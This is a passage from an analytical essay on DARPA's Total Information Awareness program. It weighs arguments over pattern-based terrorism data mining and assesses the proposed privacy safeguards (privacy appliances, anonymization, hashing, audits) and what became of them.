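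The computer scientist Ted Senator, whose earlier work Popp and Poindexter had cited for their staged method, defended the method again in 2009. His paper *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* described a population of 300 million with 3,000 terrorists. His system would apply two independent tests, 99 and 99.9 percent accurate, to a high-risk 5 percent of the population whose members were ten times as likely to be terrorists. It would then use link analysis and detect almost every group of reasonable size.

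On those numbers, at least half of the terrorists are outside the high-risk group. The system would have to find them through their links to members it had already caught. Someone would also have to know in advance how to choose the high-risk group. Senator's example describes a design that could work under stated conditions, but doesn't show that those conditions exist.

Popp's 2006 answer was therefore reasonable in principle and much stronger than calling the problem a red herring, but it depended on error rates and a degree of independence that he had not measured.

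### Can anyone write the patterns?

Searching in stages does not help if the original template describes the wrong plot. An anonymous computer scientist told Government Executive that a system built on experts' templates would recognize only the scenarios those experts had imagined. Chris Westphal, whose company had worked with DARPA in the late 1990s, said that in terrorism "there is no pattern". The templates his company had built to help the Customs Service catch drug smugglers at the Mexican border had produced "a ton of false positives".

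Westphal's example matters because it comes from use in the field, though he gave no figures. He also had a grievance against DARPA, which he said had taken the name "total information awareness" from his company.

Jonas and Harper argue that using data to write the patterns has a different problem, which is that there are too few cases to build a valid model. Companies learn to recognize credit card fraud from thousands of known examples every year, but major terrorist attacks occur once or twice every few years, and each differs from the last in planning and execution. The main dispute is whether attacks share enough smaller steps to make up for this shortage.

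Taipale argued that software could learn to recognize identity theft, money transfers, weapons purchases and surveillance of targets separately, since each occurs more often than attacks do, and then look for combinations. Red teams could also draw on training material that terrorist groups publish online, so they would not have to invent their scenarios entirely.

This makes the shortage of examples less serious but does not eliminate it. Developers might train software to recognize identity theft using cases of ordinary crime, but they would still need to determine which combinations of activities indicate terrorism, and they have few known plots to check those combinations against.

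Senator had a good reply to the complaint that templates find only plots someone has already imagined. Terrorists may repeat an attack that worked, so a system that catches only familiar methods is still useful. It also forces plotters to spend time inventing and rehearsing new methods, which gives investigators more chances to notice them.

Plotters might avoid the records that the system searches. Jensen and colleagues noted that plotters could use false identities, stop contacting one another, or create misleading transactions. Taipale answered that evasion can be noticeable. For example, British forces facing the Irish Republican Army watched side roads near their roadblocks for drivers trying to avoid the roadblocks. But a decision not to make a phone call may leave no trace in a database, whereas soldiers can see a car turn off the road.

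The two sides also disagreed about how accurate a search must be. Jonas and Harper observed that even well-aimed direct marketing fails with more than 90 percent of its recipients. Taipale replied that a search should be compared with choosing people at random. A mailing that raises the response rate from 2.5 to 5 percent halves the cost of finding each customer, even though most recipients still ignore it. He thought any appreciable improvement over random selection would help agencies direct their limited resources.

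A list made after September 11 shows the strengths of both arguments. Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, searched its records for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest terrorist ties, including ethnicity and religion. Jonas and Harper report that his final list of 1,200 names included five of the 19 hijackers, which is far better than chance. But more than 99 percent of the people on the list were not hijackers, and Asher chose his criteria after learning who the attackers were, so the list doesn't show that he could have found them beforehand.

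Taipale is right that an imperfect search can be useful, but its value depends on how much harm each mistake does. An unwanted advertisement wastes about a dollar, while a mistaken terrorism lead takes investigators away from other work and may expose an innocent person to surveillance.

By 2009 Senator, one of TIA's defenders, had conceded that mining data for patterns might not be good enough yet, or for years to come, though better techniques could change that. He agreed with Jonas and Harper that it was unlikely to be useful as the first step in screening a whole population, and said that data on commercial transactions was often neither useful nor appropriate for security work. He saw more promise in combining patterns with link analysis and applying them to existing intelligence files. His view supports TIA's work on data that agencies already held more than its research into private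 records.

The National Research Council went further in 2008, concluding that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. Popp and Poindexter could fairly reply that they wanted human analysts to make the decisions. The council also thought information technology could help those analysts, and that any success in detecting plots would require research aimed at that problem. But it expected significant rates of false positives even from well-managed programs.

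Supporters and critics also disagreed about who had to prove that the technology could work. Taipale said that critics should not reject research because the technology might not work, but acknowledged that its effectiveness still had to be determined. In written answers to the Senate, Harper (2007) replied that the burden of proof lay with the advocates, and that Taipale had only tried to refute objections, not shown how the method could succeed. The National Research Council found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the government's existing programs for detecting terrorists by automated database analysis. It said that agencies should present any such evidence to their oversight bodies.

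## Could the proposed safeguards protect people who are not suspects?

Popp proposed a system that would let analysts search the records of millions of people without learning their identities. Engineers knew how to build several parts of it, and some of those parts could protect people who are not suspects. But the design depended on a legal framework that did not exist and an overseer nobody had chosen. Its search method would also have weakened the anonymity it promised.

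### The security and privacy curves

In their 2006 article, Popp and Poindexter rejected the idea that a country must give up privacy to gain security. They drew a graph with privacy along the bottom and security up the side. A downward-sloping curve shows the combinations that current technology allows. Laws and policies determine a country's position on that curve, and the United States moved toward more security and less privacy after September 11. New privacy technology creates a second curve, farther out, with more security at the same level of privacy.

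The graph supports a weaker claim than the one Popp and Poindexter made. The new curve slopes down too, so lawmakers would still have to choose between security and privacy after the technology improved. They also described their aim as maximizing security "at an acceptable level of privacy", which would use the whole improvement to increase security. The axes have no units, and the curves do not come from data.

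Still, technology can sometimes improve security without harming privacy. Suppose the government wants to know whether anyone on a terrorist watch list has booked a flight, but the airline does not want to hand over its customers' records and the government does not want to reveal its list. Dempsey and Rosenzweig (2004) suggested in *Technologies That Can Protect Privacy as Information Is Shared to Combat Terrorism* that both sides run their names through the same one-way hash, an irreversible formula that turns a name into a string of characters. Identical names produce identical strings, so the government can find its suspects without revealing its list or seeing the other passengers' names.

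That is a subject-based query, but Popp and Poindexter wanted privacy technology mainly for pattern-based queries, which don't start from a named suspect. Dempsey and Rosenzweig thought hashing might suit only some narrow pattern-based searches.

### What counts as a violation of privacy

Under Popp and Poindexter's working definition, privacy is violated only if someone "suffers some tangible loss", such as wrongful arrest or detention. Under this definition, an agency could read an innocent person's travel, phone and bank records for years without violating their privacy, as long as the person suffered no such loss as a result.

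The Pentagon had used a broader definition three years earlier. In its May 2003 report on TIA, it described privacy mainly as freedom from government intrusion and from "unwanted exposure of sensitive information". It also counted access to a large collection of facts about one person as a privacy concern, even when each fact was harmless.

Rosenzweig (2012) made a better argument for a narrow definition in *The State of Privacy and Security*, Senate testimony that drew on his chapter in a book Popp had edited. He argued that privacy is mainly a limit on consequences. Police may watch anyone in the street, but they need reasonable suspicion to stop someone and probable cause to arrest them. He wanted a similar rule for data, under which the government could analyze records widely but would need authorization before acting against anyone.

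However, Rosenzweig's idea of a consequence was broader than tangible loss. He said that when contractors got into Barack Obama's passport file during the 2008 presidential campaign, the disclosure itself was an adverse consequence for Obama. Nobody arrested or detained Obama, so it is unclear whether Popp and Poindexter's definition would count this as a violation.

Other accounts treat surveillance itself as a harm. The National Research Council warned that people who believe the government is watching them too closely may participate less in politics and change private, legal behavior. Dempsey and Rosenzweig gave the example of people who avoid firearms training or pilot school for fear that the government will draw the wrong conclusion, a loss that occurs even if no analyst ever opens their records.

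The narrow definition also fits poorly with Popp and Poindexter's own design, which was meant to hide names from analysts. An analyst who reads a name and does nothing causes no tangible loss. Popp and Poindexter could reply that hiding names prevents later mistakes, but their safeguards make more sense under the broader definition. The narrow definition would also remove much of the trade-off in their graph, because a search of every American's records would not count as a loss of privacy until it led to something like a wrongful arrest.

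### A query, step by step

The Department of Defense argued for technical safeguards by saying that "thou shalt not" is good, but "thou cannot" is better. DARPA wanted to enforce the rules with a privacy appliance, a tamper-resistant device between the analyst and a database, instead of relying on analysts to obey them.

Suppose an analyst wants to find people who bought a chemical used in bombs and then flew twice to the same city within a month. The chemical suppliers and airlines that hold the records would each keep their data behind their own appliance, and another appliance would control the combined results. The National Research Council explained that this second layer mattered because two databases can each release data safely and still expose people once someone merges the releases.

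DARPA hired the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) to develop the appliance. A critic wrote in eWeek's *Privacy Appliance is Anything But* (2003) that it would help the government go on "fishing expeditions". PARC replied in eWeek's *Privacy Appliance Is OK* that companies would own and operate the device and decide what access to allow. That control would let a company refuse a search, but it would not protect customers of a company that was eager to cooperate. PARC also said it was studying how to protect people if the government got such access, which does not address whether the government should have it.

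Each query would arrive with the analyst's credentials and the legal authority for the search, and the appliance would reject any query that broke the rules. Dempsey and Rosenzweig described software that could do this by checking whether the user may search for the stated purpose, whether that purpose covers each type of data in the query, and which records are available for that purpose. An analyst who lied about the purpose could still get a query through.

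A larger difficulty was that, as Popp and Poindexter acknowledged, no established legal rules governed pattern-based queries, so engineers had no clear law to program. Traditional privacy principles would probably have blocked this query, since travelers give airlines their details to book a flight, not to help find bombers. Rosenzweig later argued for deliberately abandoning such limits, because these searches depend on using data for something other than the reason a company collected it. Congress would have had to settle this disagreement before the appliance could enforce a rule.

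The appliance would then remove or blur identifying details. In Popp and Poindexter's example, a record with a full name, phone number and address becomes a first name, an area code and a state. They wrote that anonymization would guarantee that nobody could identify anyone from the released data.

It is difficult to guarantee that people in a database will stay anonymous. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that gender, ZIP code and full date of birth were enough to identify 87 percent of people. Defense One reported that DARPA researchers on a later project cited her finding, but the article left out the date of birth. A rough calculation shows why that matters. A ZIP code with 10,000 residents has about 5,000 women, so gender and ZIP code alone would not identify any of them. But there are about 29,000 possible birth dates over 80 years. If births fell evenly across those dates,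 about 84 percent of the women would have a birth date that no other woman in the ZIP code shared.

Popp and Poindexter's sample record is much less specific than that. But they added that analysts would need an anonymous unique identifier to connect one query with the next. In the bomb example, the supplier and the airline would have to give the same person the same code, or nobody could tell that the buyer was also the traveler. Each new record under that code makes the person easier to identify. There may be thousands of people named Maria in Texas, but perhaps only one who flew to Denver on March 3 and again on March 20. Anyone who knows she flew on those dates can work out which code is hers and see everything else filed under it. Changing the codes often would reduce this risk but break the connections that the search needs.

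PARC planned to have the appliance track what each analyst had learned and stop answering queries once that knowledge reached a set threshold, unless an authority approved more. The Department of Defense called this a difficult technical problem, since analysts can get facts from many sources and combine them in countless ways. The appliance could not measure what an analyst already knew from a newspaper or a colleague.

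Another method, k-anonymity, makes each person indistinguishable within a group of at least k people. The National Research Council described a version that reports only a total or average for each group, and found few details on how it would work in TIA. Such figures seem unlikely to reveal a few people with an unusual combination of purchases and flights.

**Searching encoded data.** Popp and Poindexter also proposed data transformation, which encodes records so that software can search them but people cannot read them. Hashing is a simple example, but someone who knows the formula can hash all of the about one billion possible Social Security numbers and look for matches. Dempsey and Rosenzweig recommended adding a secret string, called salt, before hashing. This stops outsiders, but not insiders who know the salt. They therefore suggested having a third party that does not know the salt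 do the matching, or limiting the system to, say, 500 queries a day. At that rate, trying every Social Security number would take more than 5,000 years, although checking one person would take a single query.

Hashing also destroys information that pattern searches use. "Khalid" and "Khaleed" produce unrelated strings, so both sides must standardize spellings before hashing. Hashed dates can show that two flights took place on the same day, but not that they were less than a month apart. Some encodings preserve order or distance, but this gives an attacker clues about the original data.

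Under selective revelation, the analyst would next refine the query and receive more detail as the grounds for suspicion grew. Popp told Technology Review that the first results might be only statistics, and that the analyst would continue until "only an acceptably few individuals" matched. The analyst would then ask a legal authority for their names.

Neither Popp's interview nor the 2006 article gives a number for "acceptably few". The number matters because if a group is small enough to investigate, its members may be identifiable even without their names. InformationWeek's *Putting Controls On Fed's Automated Intelligence Gathering* reported that PARC wanted to make it harder to narrow a query to a handful of people, and that officials would in theory need the equivalent of a search warrant for that kind of information. This was a sensible addition because officials would need approval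 before the final narrowing, not only before the release of names.

The Heritage Foundation's *Defending the Pentagon's Information Awareness Program* proposed that a federal judge approve any disclosure of identities. Popp and Poindexter wanted a third-party legal authority to establish probable cause, but said the necessary framework was "currently nonexistent". Two years later, Cate (2008) was still arguing for such a framework in *Government Data Mining*.

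Even with a framework, a judge would need evidence. If the only evidence against someone were that they matched a pattern, the judge would have to know what share of the people who match it are plotters. Popp's experiments had not measured that share.

**Auditing the search.** The appliance would log who made each query, under what authority, when, and what data came back. It would encrypt the log and send it to an overseer outside the agency. The log would be "immutable", meaning that nobody could alter it without a high risk of detection. PARC also planned software to pick out unusual searches.

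Audits work best against people who break clear rules. Dempsey and Rosenzweig cited a Los Angeles police officer who searched police computers between 1994 and 2000 for information on celebrities and a former girlfriend, whom he stalked. Rosenzweig credited a strong audit system with quickly identifying the contractors in the Obama case. An audit is less useful when the analyst has a plausible excuse, and it does nothing about a harmful search that the rules allow.

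It also depends on who reads the log. Popp and Poindexter conceded that their design assumed a trusted third party, "which is often the hardest problem to solve". An overseer close to the intelligence agencies might be reluctant to challenge them. A more independent overseer would still hold a detailed record of secret investigations, which foreign spies would want to steal. Popp and Poindexter did not propose an institution for the role.

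**Correcting the data.** Self-reporting data would send a central authority information about where each record had gone and how people were using it. If a record proved false, the authority could find the copies and correct them. This would help innocent people when errors about them had spread through several agencies' files, but only while the data remained in software that supported the reporting. If an analyst retyped a name into a memo, the authority could not trace that copy.

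### Separate databases and a single view

Popp and Poindexter answered the fear of a central government database by proposing to leave the data with its owners. They wanted to "punch holes" in the barriers between agencies without tearing down the barriers themselves, which protected secret sources and let analysts develop competing explanations.

This arrangement has advantages. A thief who breaks into one company's system gets only that company's records, and a company can cut off access later. The Department of Defense argued that the practical risk of misuse would rise if the government took full possession of the data.

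But DARPA's schedule for Genisys, the IAO's database program, also called for "virtually centralized databases with no practical size limit" by the end of fiscal 2005. The department acknowledged that scattered records have a "practical obscurity" and that TIA's search tools could eliminate it. Cate argued that Americans had enjoyed much of their privacy because finding out about them took money and work.

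Leaving data in place reduces the risk that it will be stolen or stored permanently, but it doesn't reduce how much an authorized analyst can learn. In a 1989 decision that Dempsey and Rosenzweig quoted, the Supreme Court saw "a vast difference" between records scattered among courthouses and police stations and a computerized summary in one place. A virtual database could produce such a summary on demand, and only the limits in the privacy appliance would prevent this.

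### The policy principles

Popp and Yen (2006), in *Emergent Information Technologies and Enabling Policies for Counter-Terrorism*, brought together work on counterterrorism software and on the policies to govern it. Popp and Poindexter took the principles in their article from Rosenzweig's chapter in that book:

- New technology should build in existing legal limits on access to personal data.
- Systems should hide identities and keep data separate where possible.
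- Identification by a computer should lead to more investigation, not directly to arrest.
- Technical safeguards should detect and deter abuse.
- The executive branch should answer to Congress for how it uses the technology.
- The law should provide a strong way to correct false positives.
- Training, oversight and penalties should govern the people who use the system.

Rosenzweig's testimony contains a good example of the third principle. In June 2003, a border screening system selected Ra'ed al-Banna, a Jordanian with a valid business visa, for extra questioning at Chicago's O'Hare airport. The software only chose whom to question. The officer who questioned al-Banna found his answers evasive and decided to refuse him entry. In February 2005, al-Banna carried out a car bombing in Iraq that killed more than 125 people. Rosenzweig admitted that nobody knows what al-Banna had intended to do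 in the United States.

The principle on correcting false positives is harder to apply in secret work. People can't challenge an error they don't know about, and Rosenzweig thought it impossible to let potential terrorists see what data the government held on them. An innocent person whom the system had wrongly flagged would not see that data either.

Dempsey and Rosenzweig wrote that anonymization, access rules and audits could reduce deliberate abuse, security breaches, the use of a system for new purposes, and public unease about combined data. They did not think these tools would solve mistaken identity or faulty inference. Those problems required better data, oversight and a way to obtain redress.

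### What happened to the research

DARPA's main program for developing the safeguards was Genisys Privacy Protection. The $13.8 million planned for it over three years was about 3 percent of the funding requested for the whole office.

The program was due to produce its first privacy algorithms by the end of fiscal 2003, a "trusted guard" for personal data a year later, and automated auditing by the end of fiscal 2006. Analysts were already using TIA's tools on real intelligence data in 2003, years before the last of these safeguards was due.

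PARC's work on the appliance ended when Congress stopped TIA's funding in 2003, according to the National Research Council. ARDA took over other parts of TIA, but Government Executive reported in 2006 that ARDA had dropped the privacy program and the work on audit trails. The legislation that let parts of TIA continue did not mention privacy research, so it is unclear how much Congress and ARDA were each responsible for ending it.

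The National Research Council noted that the operators of later systems, including MATRIX (a data-sharing system for state police), still promised privacy protection and selective revelation but had no research program to support those promises.

Taipale, who had written an article with Popp and others in 2005, argued that designers should build privacy controls into technology from the start, because law alone would provide only brittle protection. TIA supports his concern, since its analytical tools survived but its privacy research did not. It also shows a limit to his approach, because an agency can leave out a technical safeguard unless the law requires it.

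After TIA closed, Popp told Erwin that it was time for the government to invest in protecting citizens' personal data. This was consistent with what he had said in 2003, when DARPA was already paying for research into such protection.

DARPA returned to the subject in 2015 with its Brandeis program. The privacy blogger Dissent (2015), in *UMass Amherst Computer scientists receive grant to enhance data privacy*, reported a $2.8 million grant over four and a half years for data systems that would block the use of personal records for any purpose other than the intended one. The privacy appliance could have enforced such a rule, but TIA's searches of commercial records would have broken that rule.

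### The techniques in 2026

As of 2026, several of these techniques are in ordinary use, though separately. Many organizations restrict access to records by job and log who opens them. Companies match hashed customer lists. Web browsers use public, tamper-evident logs to help check the certificates that identify websites. The US Census Bureau added statistical noise to its 2020 results to make it harder to work out individual answers.

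Combining such protections with detailed analysis remains difficult. In a report on a workshop about access to sensitive data, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a policy group, described analysis as the "unsolved layer" when discussing protective hardware. One of the workshop's open problems was how to govern the results of federated evaluation, in which software runs where the data are stored. The National Research Council raised a similar problem in 2008, when it asked how TIA's designers would combine computation on encrypted data with limits on what the results revealed.

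There is little public evidence about whether intelligence agencies use selective revelation or self-reporting data, or whether any has built a complete privacy appliance.
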